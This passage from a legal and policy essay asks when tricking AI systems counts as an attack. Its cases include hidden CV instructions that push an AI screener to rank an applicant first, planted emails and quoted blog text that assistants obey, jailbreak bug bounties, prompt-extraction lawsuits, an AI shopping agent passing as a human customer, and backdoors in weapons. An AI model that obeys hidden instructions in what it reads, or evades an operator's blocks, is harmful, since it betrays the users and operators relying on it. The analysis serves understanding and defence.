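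ICML used the same technique for its 2026 conference. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, for any chatbot that read them to include certain phrases in its review. They found those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

A detector looking for hidden instructions would flag the organisers' text as readily as the authors', because both concealed an instruction from human readers and relied on software to carry it out. But the organisers are responsible for the fairness of the reviews and were enforcing a rule that the reviewers had accepted. Their instruction also marked the review without changing its verdict. The authors had no such role and were trying to decide the outcome of a competition they had entered.

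### Instructions in a CV

Careers advisers recommend repeating the words of a job advertisement in a CV. An applicant who does this is responding to a known decision rule, as in strategic classification. If the applicant has the skills those words describe, the employer learns something useful. Hidden keywords, such as "accounting" repeated in white type, are more doubtful. They may describe the applicant accurately, but the applicant doesn't want a person to see how often they appear.

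A hidden instruction to rank the applicant first gives the employer no information about the applicant. It is meant to replace the employer's judgment with the applicant's, so it seems fair to call it an attack on the employer's system. Like frames with a computed pattern, concealment is good evidence of intent, because an applicant has few innocent reasons to write something that only software will read.

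The applicant could reply that the employer started it by letting software reject people whose applications nobody had read. The same argument supports D's frames, and it has some force if the software screens poorly or unfairly. But D may evade a camera without taking anything from another protester, whereas this applicant gains at a rival's expense. If an employer interviews the ten highest-ranked of 200 applicants, someone who moves from 60th place to first pushes the person in tenth place off the list.

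### How far the boundary between people goes

The bounty rules suggest a simple test, under which a prompt is an attack only if it makes a model act against someone other than the prompt's writer. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft (2024) drew a similar distinction in a company podcast. He said that if a prompt injection can harm other users, researchers must report it and Microsoft will deal with it at once. If it only makes the AI behave a little differently, he said, the question is whether it deserves a bounty. The test would count planted emails and the hidden line in a CV as attacks, but not rewording or most jailbreaks.

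A private jailbreak can produce something that could hurt other people. Suppose a user gets a model to explain in detail how to make a dangerous pathogen. The user wrote the prompt, read the answer, and affected nobody else's account. But the possible victims may never have used a language model, and any harm would happen long after the session ended.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for this kind of report through channels separate from their ordinary bounties. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to find one prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that reliably works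 across a wide range of prompts, if it extracts detailed harmful information about biological threats. The maximum was $25,000 in an earlier round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Both current programmes require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, since a published jailbreak could help the people the programmes are meant to stop.

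These programmes avoid some of Google's practical objections. Staff can use a fixed set of questions to measure how much a jailbreak reveals, and because they ask for a universal technique, they don't have to pay separately for every prompt that produces one bad answer. Many universal jailbreaks could still exist, but each would be worth knowing about. When Anthropic announced its first such programme, it justified the focus on universal jailbreaks by the "far-reaching consequences" that could follow if someone exploited them.

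Universality is only a rough guide to danger, however. A narrow jailbreak that works on a single question could do more harm than a universal one if a poisoner needs that question answered. A jailbreak adds little danger if the same instructions are in any library, but it may add a lot if they aren't, even though the user's conduct is the same. Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere, and OpenAI's public rules exclude information that is easy to find with a search engine.

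It is also unclear whether the test should count the operator as the other person. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of ways to evade a suspension or ban, and of outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason. Neither has to hurt another user. If the operator counts, these are attacks, but so is every jailbreak, because the operator has forbidden it. If the operator doesn't count, C could evade a ban without attacking anyone. The companies seem to treat violations of their accounts and secrets as attacks, but not violations of their content rules. That is defensible, since a banned user has lost the right to use the service, while someone who jailbreaks a model is usually a customer breaking a rule.

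Text can also cross the boundary by accident. A security blog might quote a malicious instruction to warn its readers, and an assistant summarising the page might obey it. The reader would lose as much data as if a criminal had written the page, but the blogger intended no harm and so is in A's position. The assistant has a vulnerability even though nobody attacked it, and a company would be wrong to wait for proof of an attacker before fixing it.

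Much of the text that crosses the boundary is welcome. A colleague's email asking everyone to use a new template should change how an assistant handles the next document. The user would agree to that, but not to an email telling the assistant to forward the company's contracts to a stranger. The difference depends on whether the writer had permission to direct the assistant in that matter, whether or not anyone hid the words. ICML's organisers had a much better claim to that permission than the authors who asked for praise.

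Permission doesn't separate serious private jailbreaks from trivial ones, though, because the operator has forbidden both a rude joke and a pathogen recipe. The recipe is worth $50,000 to OpenAI because of the harm it could do to people outside the conversation.

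## When the law treats tricking a system as an attack

Lawyers have also had to decide whether a trick becomes an attack when it is done without permission or when it causes harm. US computer crime law depends mainly on permission, because Congress wrote it to stop people from breaking into computers. Harm matters more in the law of war, where a fooled weapon can kill bystanders, and the difficult cases are about how much harm someone could foresee.

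### Access and damage

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) recounts the popular story that the law began with President Reagan watching *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Two of the CFAA's prohibitions could apply to someone who tricks an AI system.

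The CFAA's access rule makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. Its damage rule makes it an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, software or a whole system. The CFAA covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and one court applied it to a mobile phone. Prison terms can reach 20 years for repeat offenders or offences that threaten life, and victims can also sue.

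A person can violate the damage rule without breaking into a system. Courts have applied it to Mitra, who jammed the radio system that police and emergency dispatchers used, and to Carlson, who sent thousands of emails to a single address. Mitra's case is probably the best precedent for prosecuting someone who fools a sensor, because he only sent a signal to a receiver built to pick up signals. But his signal stopped other people from using the system, whereas a camera that fails to recognise D still works for everyone else. The activists who immobilised driverless taxis with traffic cones acted more like Mitra than D does.

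### The poker machine

In *United States v. Kane*, as Calo and colleagues describe it, a gambler discovered that an electronic poker machine would declare him the winner if he pressed buttons in a particular order, and he won a great deal of money this way. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but would not hold him liable under the CFAA, because he had not bypassed any security measure.

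Kane knew the machine was making a mistake, and he caused the mistake on purpose for money. His intent was not enough to make this hacking, because any player could press those buttons. The ruling is unpublished, so it has limited weight as a precedent, but its reasoning would help B and C. They also give a machine an input it was built to receive, and profit because it handles the input badly.

It would help E less, because the camera at E's door is itself the security measure, whereas the buttons on a poker machine are there for playing poker.

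### A stop sign and a shoplifter

Calo and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, tested the CFAA on five invented cases. In the most serious, an engineer at a driverless car company finds a way to alter a stop sign so that a car speeds up instead of stopping. Her boss takes his own cars off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

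In another example, a woman steals from a grocery store that has face recognition cameras. She wears makeup that she knows will cause the software to misidentify her as someone else, though it doesn't disguise her from other shoppers or the staff.

One can reasonably argue that the boss violated the damage rule. The altered sign sent false information to the car and endangered the public, and courts have read the CFAA broadly when public safety was at stake. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply, and it seems odd to excuse him because he used paint instead.

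The argument against liability is about as strong. He didn't bypass any security protocol or break any terms of service. Calo and colleagues think it "feels like a stretch" to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission comparable to flooding a server. The car's detector was also undamaged, and it worked as it had before but misidentified one sign.

Calo and colleagues are worried because both arguments apply equally well to the shoplifter. They expect that a judge might well let the prosecution proceed when a driver has been injured. The next prosecutor could then cite that decision against someone wearing makeup, and the judge would need a reason to treat her differently.

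Physical injury doesn't reliably separate attacks from ordinary evasion, because fooling a car doesn't always injure anyone and fooling a camera sometimes could. The CFAA also doesn't always require harm if the computer belongs to the government and serves security purposes. A traveller who wore makeup at an airport so that the security agency's cameras wouldn't recognise her might therefore be at risk of liability, even if she then boarded her flight like everyone else. D might be too, if the police run the cameras at the protest.

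Another possible test is whether the person had a right to make the change. The boss had no right to paint a stop sign, but the shoplifter may put what she likes on her own face. This test matches most people's intuitions, but the CFAA is about permission to use or damage a computer, not permission to paint a sign. A town could prosecute the boss for defacing the sign under a law that doesn't mention computers.

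The CFAA also punishes attempts, which raises further difficulties. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who wears anti-surveillance makeup all day is attempting an offence at every camera she passes, and whether the person who defaces a sign is attempting one against every passing car, including those driven by humans.

Their other three cases are just as hard to classify:

- An abusive man hides a sound in a television advertisement that makes his former partner's voice assistant post her location. The assistant takes voice commands from anyone in the room, so he used a mechanism that was open to him.
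- Teenagers teach a lender's crowd-sourced model that skateboarders are cautious people, and one of them gets a loan and defaults. They filled in the ratings the lender had asked the public for, much as Kane pressed the buttons.
- An employee with legitimate access to a medical model reconstructs the private data behind it by asking it unusual questions.

Calo and colleagues don't propose a precise rule. They want Congress to narrow prosecutors' discretion and to exempt people who test AI systems for safety or bias, since the CFAA has no exception for research. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Calo and colleagues also want regulators to be able to penalise a company whose product is too easy to trick. They admit this is in some tension with their fear of calling tricks hacking, but they resolve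 it sensibly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could require reasonable protection against known tricks without deciding that everyone who uses one is a hacker.

### Why evasion mostly fell outside the act

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) reached a firmer conclusion than Calo and colleagues had. They imagined a paying customer of an online image recognition service whose terms of use forbid reverse engineering, disruption and copying, and considered what the customer might do to the model.

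At the time, US appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four held that it included using permitted access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or terms of service. Three required more, which in practice meant getting past a technical barrier to off-limits information. The table gives some of the verdicts under each reading of the access rule, then under the damage rule.

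| What the customer does | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the model with an altered input | No | No | No |
| Copies the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Makes the model do an unrelated task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupts the data it learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampers with the model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |

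Evasion is the only one of these for which all three answers are no. The customer doesn't get past a barrier or break any of the assumed terms. Nor does the customer destroy or corrupt anything, because the model only gives a wrong answer.

The verdict on unrelated tasks is hard to reconcile with this. In the example, researchers used specially designed pictures to get an image classifier to count squares. Siva Kumar and colleagues hold that this impairs the system's integrity, although the model is unchanged, as it is after an ordinary evasion. The first row should also be "yes" under the damage rule if getting an unintended answer counts as an impairment, but the row on unrelated tasks should probably be "no" if an impairment has to leave something broken.

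Their conclusion about evasion also depends on the customer having a right to be there. When a laptop unlocks by face, the recognition software is the barrier. If E wore the frames to unlock an employee's laptop and read the files, E would have entered a computer without permission and obtained information, which is close to the central case the access rule was written for.

### What Van Buren changed

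The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Van Buren, a police officer, had accepted money to search a police database, not knowing that the offer was part of an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a bad reason for looking at permitted information isn't enough. Someone exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

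Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted and welcomed this result. They argued that terms of service deter researchers but not criminals, who ignore them, and that companies would have more reason to build technical defences if they couldn't rely on such terms.

The decision removed the basis for most of the entries under the broad reading, because they assumed that breaking the terms of use could be enough. But the court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier can. It also didn't interpret the damage rule, so the uncertainty about the stop sign remains.

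For the people in glasses, motive matters much less under *Van Buren* than under the ISO definition of a presentation attack. B's wish to go unrecognised can't turn permitted access into a violation. It also isn't clear that walking past a camera connected to the shop's computer counts as accessing that computer.

### Prompts in court

The CFAA applies more naturally to prompts than to faces, because a language model's user sends something to a computer. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used "stolen credentials and malicious inputs" to copy OpenEvidence's product, which answers questions about diagnoses and treatments. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on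 non-medical use, then entered dozens of prompts meant to make the AI reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence calls these prompt injections, although the user typed them, as in a jailbreak.

The complaint joins two acts that the law might treat differently. Using someone else's identity to get past a restriction looks like access without permission, whether or not the product uses AI. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is more like Kane pressing buttons. OpenEvidence might reply that the instructions were off limits in *Van Buren*'s sense. But often only the model's training to refuse protects them, and a court would have to decide whether a refusal that clever wording can overcome is a barrier or just an unreliable answer.

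No court seems to have decided this question in these cases. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the suit in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), but in August 2025 Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was also suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case was still contested in late November 2025, when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", as Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity,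 Inc. et al* records.

### Amazon and the disguised shopper

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that such agents weren't welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's.

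The case involves a kind of evasion, because software was passing as a person to a system that would otherwise have turned it away. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, after finding that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its California equivalent (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) summarises the decision). On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order.

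The appeals court considered who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not rule on the missing label. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the customer's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Following *Van Buren*, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

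McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges were worried about those customers, who on Amazon's theory might have been committing a crime by letting an assistant shop for them. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges stressed that they were ruling only on "access" under the hacking laws, on the facts before them, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

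The case went back to the lower court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left its own ruling in place.

If a court extended this reasoning to glasses, it would focus on the person wearing them in front of the camera, and a company that only sold patterned frames would be harder to hold liable under the access rule. But the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account, points out that a software provider may cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. A seller who computed each pair for a named customer and a particular door would be a good candidate for crossing that line.

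### Laws that reach the input

Amazon had also relied on California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly. Rijo notes that the definition includes causing input to a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions. Read literally, that could cover anyone who walks past a camera, including A, but the person must also lack permission. The Ninth Circuit held that this claim failed, like the federal one, because Perplexity wasn't the one causing the access.

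Germany's computer fraud law, section 263a of its Criminal Code, covers anyone who influences the result of a data processing operation, for instance by using incorrect data or by otherwise interfering with the process without authorisation. The offence does not depend on access, but the person must be seeking an unlawful financial gain and must cause someone else a financial loss. The maximum sentence is five years.

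This law would have put Kane at greater legal risk. In 1994, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to a player who emptied slot machines using illegally obtained knowledge of their program. Kane found his flaw by playing, which might have spared him a conviction, but a German court would not have needed to find that he broke a security measure. The law also seems to fit the man in wigs who deceived ID.me's identity check to collect unemployment benefits.

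German law is a poor fit for most of the people in glasses because it requires gain and loss. B and D aren't after money. The shoplifter in makeup is, but the store loses its groceries because she carries them out, not because its software misidentifies her. The requirement means the law can cover false inputs without criminalizing everyone who wears sunglasses, but it may also miss E, if E wants to look around the office and takes nothing.

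### Who is attacking when a weapon is fooled

Armies have long used camouflage, smoke and decoys to mislead each other's weapons, and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, generally allows it. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, examines what changes when the weapon uses AI and the trick is designed for its model. Suppose one side prints a pattern on handbags that makes the other side's automatic gun turret misidentify them as rifles, and the turret fires on a market. In a sense, both the turret's owner and whoever printed the bags carried out the shooting.

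In the law of war, "attack" has a technical meaning. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A soldier who shoots back at an ambush is therefore attacking, and may be acting lawfully. If an act counts as an attack, the law requires the attacker to check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

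When Kwik asks whether sunglasses are an attack, the issue is who has to perform those duties. If each side can say the other was the attacker, perhaps neither will perform them, and civilians will suffer.

Many lawyers now hold that a cyber operation is an attack if it has violent consequences, even if the operation isn't violent in itself. The same test could apply to tricking an AI system with a sticker or a printed bag. Some would add that the consequences must be intended or expected, because otherwise people would be responsible for attacks they couldn't have foreseen.

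### Degrees of control

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement by an international group of experts, comes closest to a rule and is influential but not binding. Under the manual, someone who "wrests control of a weapon system" takes on responsibility for how it is used, according to how much control they have and for how long. According to Kwik, its commentary also covers people who interfere with a weapon without taking it over. In the table, the user is the side that deployed the weapon and the opponent is the side that interferes with it.

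| What the opponent does | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|
| Takes full control | The opponent |
| Makes the weapon strike targets of the opponent's choice | The opponent |
| Means to make it strike civilians or strike indiscriminately | The opponent |
| Foreseeably makes it indiscriminate, without meaning to | The user, though the opponent may breach a general duty of care |
| Struggles with the user for control | Perhaps impossible to assign to either |

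Two opponents could therefore display the same pattern, with the same effect on a weapon, and only the one who wanted indiscriminate fire would count as an attacker. Kwik finds it peculiar that so much depends on what someone wanted. That test may suit a criminal trial, but these duties exist to make sure somebody protects civilians.

William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, makes a similar distinction. In his view, someone who "parries" a blow by redirecting it away from its intended object doesn't become an attacker, because they aren't using the weapon as their own. Kwik puts more weight on what the opponent knew, and would give them the attacker's duties if they could reasonably foresee that the weapon would become indiscriminate. Kwik argues that even a careful user often can't detect a pattern until the weapon misfires, so the opponent may be the only one able to prevent the harm.

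In the Second World War, British intelligence fed Germany false reports that led its forces to bomb the wrong places, including civilian neighbourhoods. Kwik presumes that Britain wanted to divert the bombs from their real targets, not to destroy homes. On the traditional view, a bomb that misses because of deception is still an attack by whoever dropped it, and Boothby would presumably call the reports a parry. If the foreseeability test also covered deceiving people, Britain's false reports might have counted as an attack. Kwik proposes the test only for tricks on AI because they are so hard to detect, but the Germans couldn't easily tell that the reports were false either.

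### Five strategies

Kwik sorts tricks by what the opponent hopes to achieve. A false positive here means the weapon treats a non-target as a target, and a false negative means it misses a real target.

| Strategy | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon takes its own side's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Patterned bags draw a turret's fire onto villagers | Yes |
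| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes shots on tanks that aren't there | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | Patterned uniforms make soldiers invisible to the weapon | Usually not |
| Random drop | The weapon becomes less accurate in every way | If harm was reasonably foreseeable |

The first two strategies aim at violence, so they are attacks even if they fail. A military false positive can be lawful, since an army may destroy its enemy's tanks, but the opponent has to consider any civilians nearby. Deliberately turning a weapon on civilians is unlawful and possibly a war crime.

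With an agnostic false positive, the opponent doesn't care what the weapon hits as long as it isn't the real target. Kwik doesn't accept this indifference as an excuse. In an open field the wasted shots may land in the grass, but in a city some will probably hit people, and the trick counts as an attack if the opponent knows that.

A random drop in accuracy is easier to cause than a specific error and may be enough to make the user withdraw the weapon, but its effects are harder to predict. If the weapon guards convoys and the trick works in towns, whoever devised the trick should expect civilian casualties. If someone instead corrupts the training data of a weapon that its owner won't use until next month, in a place the owner hasn't chosen, Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the saboteur to weigh, although a general duty to take care may still apply.

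Corrupting training data is less likely to count as an attack than planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that stays dormant until the person who planted it shows the system a chosen trigger. That person decides when and where the weapon malfunctions and can see who is there.

### Hiding from the weapon

Hiding one's own soldiers from the enemy's weapon is the strategy most like walking past a camera in sunglasses. In one of Kwik's examples, an army corrupts the enemy's model so that it classifies anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then issues sunglasses to its troops. This makes the weapon less violent, so on the ordinary reading it is not an attack.

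A broader reading of "attack" is possible. The legal scholar Nils Melzer includes in hostilities any act designed to harm the enemy by "directly adversely affecting military operations or military capacity". By similar reasoning, a cyber operation that switched off an air defence system would be an attack even if it injured nobody. If so, a pattern that made a whole army invisible could be one too, because it would disable the enemy's weapons about as effectively as blowing them up. Kwik leaves the question open but says the answer would change little in practice, because precautions are easy to take when the trick puts few civilians at risk.

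Hiding can still break other rules. Soldiers may not gain protection by pretending to be civilians or Red Cross staff. Kwik separates an opponent who needs the model to output a protected label from one who will accept any label except "soldier". E and D differ in the same way, since E must match one employee and D doesn't care whom the software identifies. The intent to abuse the law's protection is easier to establish when the opponent needs the protected label. But Kwik leans towards the view that the ban covers only deceiving humans, because a machine can't be fooled and merely runs its program. The case for a violation is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because the screen shows Red Cross staff.

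The Ninth Circuit likewise refused to treat Perplexity's assistant as a person who could break the law. In both fields, lawyers look for the human on either side of the machine, which is hard when a door or a turret operates with nobody watching.

### What the user still has to do

The side that deployed the weapon keeps its own duties even when its opponent takes on those of an attacker. It must keep checking that the weapon is reliable, make it resistant to known tricks and intervene if the weapon begins to endanger civilians. Kwik limits these duties to tricks that the deploying side could foresee and identify. An army that trained its model on data of unknown origin has a weaker excuse than one that took every reasonable step and still missed an expertly hidden backdoor.

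The opponent still has some duties when a trick isn't an attack. It must take constant care to spare civilians, and it may not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon go violently out of control in a crowded street. But it doesn't have to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the opponent breaks these rules, the user must still obey its own.

More than one party can be responsible when someone tricks a system. Calo and colleagues argue that a company can be at fault for selling a system that is too easy to trick, whether or not the person who tricks it is a hacker. The company behind E's door could likewise be both careless and the victim of an intruder.

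### The two tests and the five cases

None of the people in glasses is attacking anyone in the law-of-war sense, because they aren't in an armed conflict and don't cause violence. A casino's lawyer who cited Kwik to show that C had launched an attack would be misusing the word. But judging people by the harm they could foresee doesn't require a war, so that standard can be compared with the CFAA's test of permission.

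| Case | Permission, under the CFAA | Harm that the person could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| A, sun | No violation | None to speak of |
| B, shop | Probably no violation | Very little |
| C, casino | The ban concerns a building, not a computer | Depends on the reason for the ban |
| D, protest | Probably no violation, with more risk if police run the cameras | Software may take D for someone else |
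| E, office door | Doubtful for a door, strong for a laptop | An intruder inside, and an employee under suspicion |

Permission separates C from B only if it means permission to be in the casino. The CFAA concerns permission to use a computer, which the casino never gave or refused C. The casino would do better to rely on trespass law.

It is unclear whether E violated the CFAA. E fooled a security measure to enter an office, but may not have obtained any information. A prosecutor could argue that E damaged the integrity of the door log, because it now shows that an employee came in when she didn't. But by that argument, anyone who signs up for a website under a false name might be damaging a computer. E's clearest offence is probably entering a building without permission.

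Foreseeable harm better explains why E's act is serious. It also offers an answer to Calo and colleagues' objection that harm can't separate the stop sign from the makeup because either trick may or may not cause harm. One can judge what the person had reason to expect from the machine's mistake, whatever happened in the end. The boss who painted the signs should have expected a crash, while a woman who wears the same makeup to walk through a station has no reason to expect that anyone will be hurt. The shoplifter expects the store to lose money, but that loss comes from her theft, which is a crime with or without the makeup.

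C's case shows how much this test depends on facts that aren't about the system. If the casino banned C for cheating, C can foresee that the casino will lose money. If C asked for the ban because of a gambling problem, C is the person most likely to be hurt.

D could harm a stranger, because the software may mistake D for someone else, as it did more often with disguised people in Petrelli and colleagues' test. If D had read that study and knew the police were arresting people on a match alone, the risk to a stranger would be foreseeable, and D would have a reason to choose frames that produce no match over frames that produce a wrong one. The police would have at least as strong a reason not to make arrests on that basis.

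## What counts as a security incident

An operator has to decide what to log and whom to tell long before a court considers whether anyone broke the law. A camera can fail in several ways that aren't security incidents, and the published definitions differ on what counts as one.

### From an error to an incident

Suppose the company behind E's door records everything that goes wrong there. It would need at least six categories.

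| Term | Meaning | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The system gives a wrong answer | An employee looks down at a phone and the door stays shut |
| Flaw | The system tends to behave in a way nobody wants | The door often stays shut for employees in hats |
| Vulnerability | Someone could exploit a weakness | A printed pattern can make a stranger match an employee |
| Attempted attack | Someone tries to exploit a weakness | E wears the pattern, but the door stays shut |
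| Near miss | Harm could have followed but didn't | The door opens, and a guard stops E in the lobby |
| Incident | Security fails, harm follows, or both, depending on the definition | E gets in and steals a laptop |

The company can discover a vulnerability without an attack, for example when its own engineer tests a pattern. One vulnerability can lead to several incidents, and an incident may depend on more than one vulnerability. If E got in because the pattern worked and the lobby guard had gone home, fixing either weakness might have stopped E.

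CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. It defines an attacker as someone who acts "with malicious intent". B wants the shop's recognition to fail but means no harm, so B could apparently carry out an attack without being an attacker.

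### Three definitions

The general definition for computer systems comes from US law. NIST's glossary page *Computer Security Incident* collects several versions. The one in NIST's incident handling guide covers any event that, "without lawful authority", puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data in actual or imminent danger. It also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, and imminent threats of such violations. The definition doesn't require harm, so E's entry counts even if E only looks around, and an attempt might count if it came close enough to succeeding.

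The part about policies is broad, though it doesn't cover B, who breaks no rule. If A works behind E's door and ignores the sign about sunglasses, A has broken a policy, and the company has an incident. C's entry probably counts too, because a casino's ban is a kind of security policy. D may break the law by wearing frames in a designated protest area. Read literally, the part about policies would cover that as well, although the law has nothing to do with computers.

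The second definition starts with harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set it out for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
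- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

"Use" includes misuse, intentional or not, and harm to property includes financial loss. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials spent more than 18 months on these definitions.

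Under this definition, the operator can cause the incident. Rite Aid's staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Nobody had attacked the software, but the system's use had led to harm. If police cameras recognised D correctly and the surveillance violated D's rights, D would be the victim of an AI incident that might have been prevented if the frames had worked.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) combines the security and harm approaches. It defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the harms the OECD lists.

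The table applies all three definitions to the five cases, assuming that the software makes an error in each.

| Case | NIST | OECD | Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sun | Only if A breaks a policy | No | No |
| B, shop | Probably not | No | No |
| C, casino | Yes, if the ban is a security policy | If someone is harmed | If someone is harmed |
| D, protest | Possibly, if the frames are illegal there | If, say, police arrest a stranger | If, say, police arrest a stranger |
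| E, office door | Yes | If E steals or damages something, for example | If E steals or damages something, for example |

If C asked for the ban because of a gambling problem and then loses a month's wages, the casino has had an incident under the two definitions that require harm, and C is both the person who evaded its cameras and the victim.

### When integrity means accuracy

The last two columns agree because Bieringer and colleagues use an international standard's definition of integrity, the "property of accuracy and completeness". Their reporting form gives a wrong result as an example of lost integrity. Every misread face therefore affects the system's integrity, so the security half of the definition excludes none of the five cases. It would exclude harm from a system that worked accurately, such as harm from correctly identifying D.

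The US statute behind NIST's wording defines integrity more narrowly, as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and includes ensuring its authenticity. B's sunglasses don't modify any stored information. E has a stronger effect, because the door log now contains a false entry.

If integrity means accuracy, only the harm condition keeps the number of incidents manageable. Suppose 2,000 employees each use the office door twice a day and the camera wrongly rejects them 1% of the time. That is 40 losses of integrity a day, or 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. The harm condition excludes nearly all of these from the count of incidents, and it also excludes B's harmless trip to the shop.

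But it also removes E's entry if the guard stops E in the lobby. The OECD would at least call that a hazard. Bieringer and colleagues have no separate category for near misses, although the company could use their form to report the vulnerability without an incident.

Their definition doesn't mention an attacker either. Porcha Woodruff's arrest followed an inaccurate match and harmed her, so on a literal reading it was an AI security incident. They clearly don't intend this, because they write that unethical uses of AI are "fundamentally different" from security incidents in having no attacker, and they include a question about malicious intent to check that a report belongs in the collection. Yet one of their sample answers is "no", for a user who didn't know that a system hadn't been trained on a particular disease. If that user came to harm, the event would meet the definition even though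 it fails the check for malicious intent.

Requiring an attacker in the definition would exclude Woodruff's arrest, but also some events that a security team needs to see, such as a data leak caused by an instruction that a blogger quoted only as a warning. The company would also have to establish intent before it could classify any event.

Authenticity, which means that something is what it claims to be, might have helped distinguish E from B, C and D, because E claims to be an employee and the others don't claim to be anyone. The standard's definition of security, which Bieringer and colleagues quote, lists authenticity along with confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and reliability. The definition of an incident keeps only three of these six properties and leaves out authenticity, the one that best distinguishes impersonation from evasion.

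### Safety and security

The dispute over attackers is partly about whether an event belongs to AI safety or AI security. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what each protects. Safety protects people from the AI system, while security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders.

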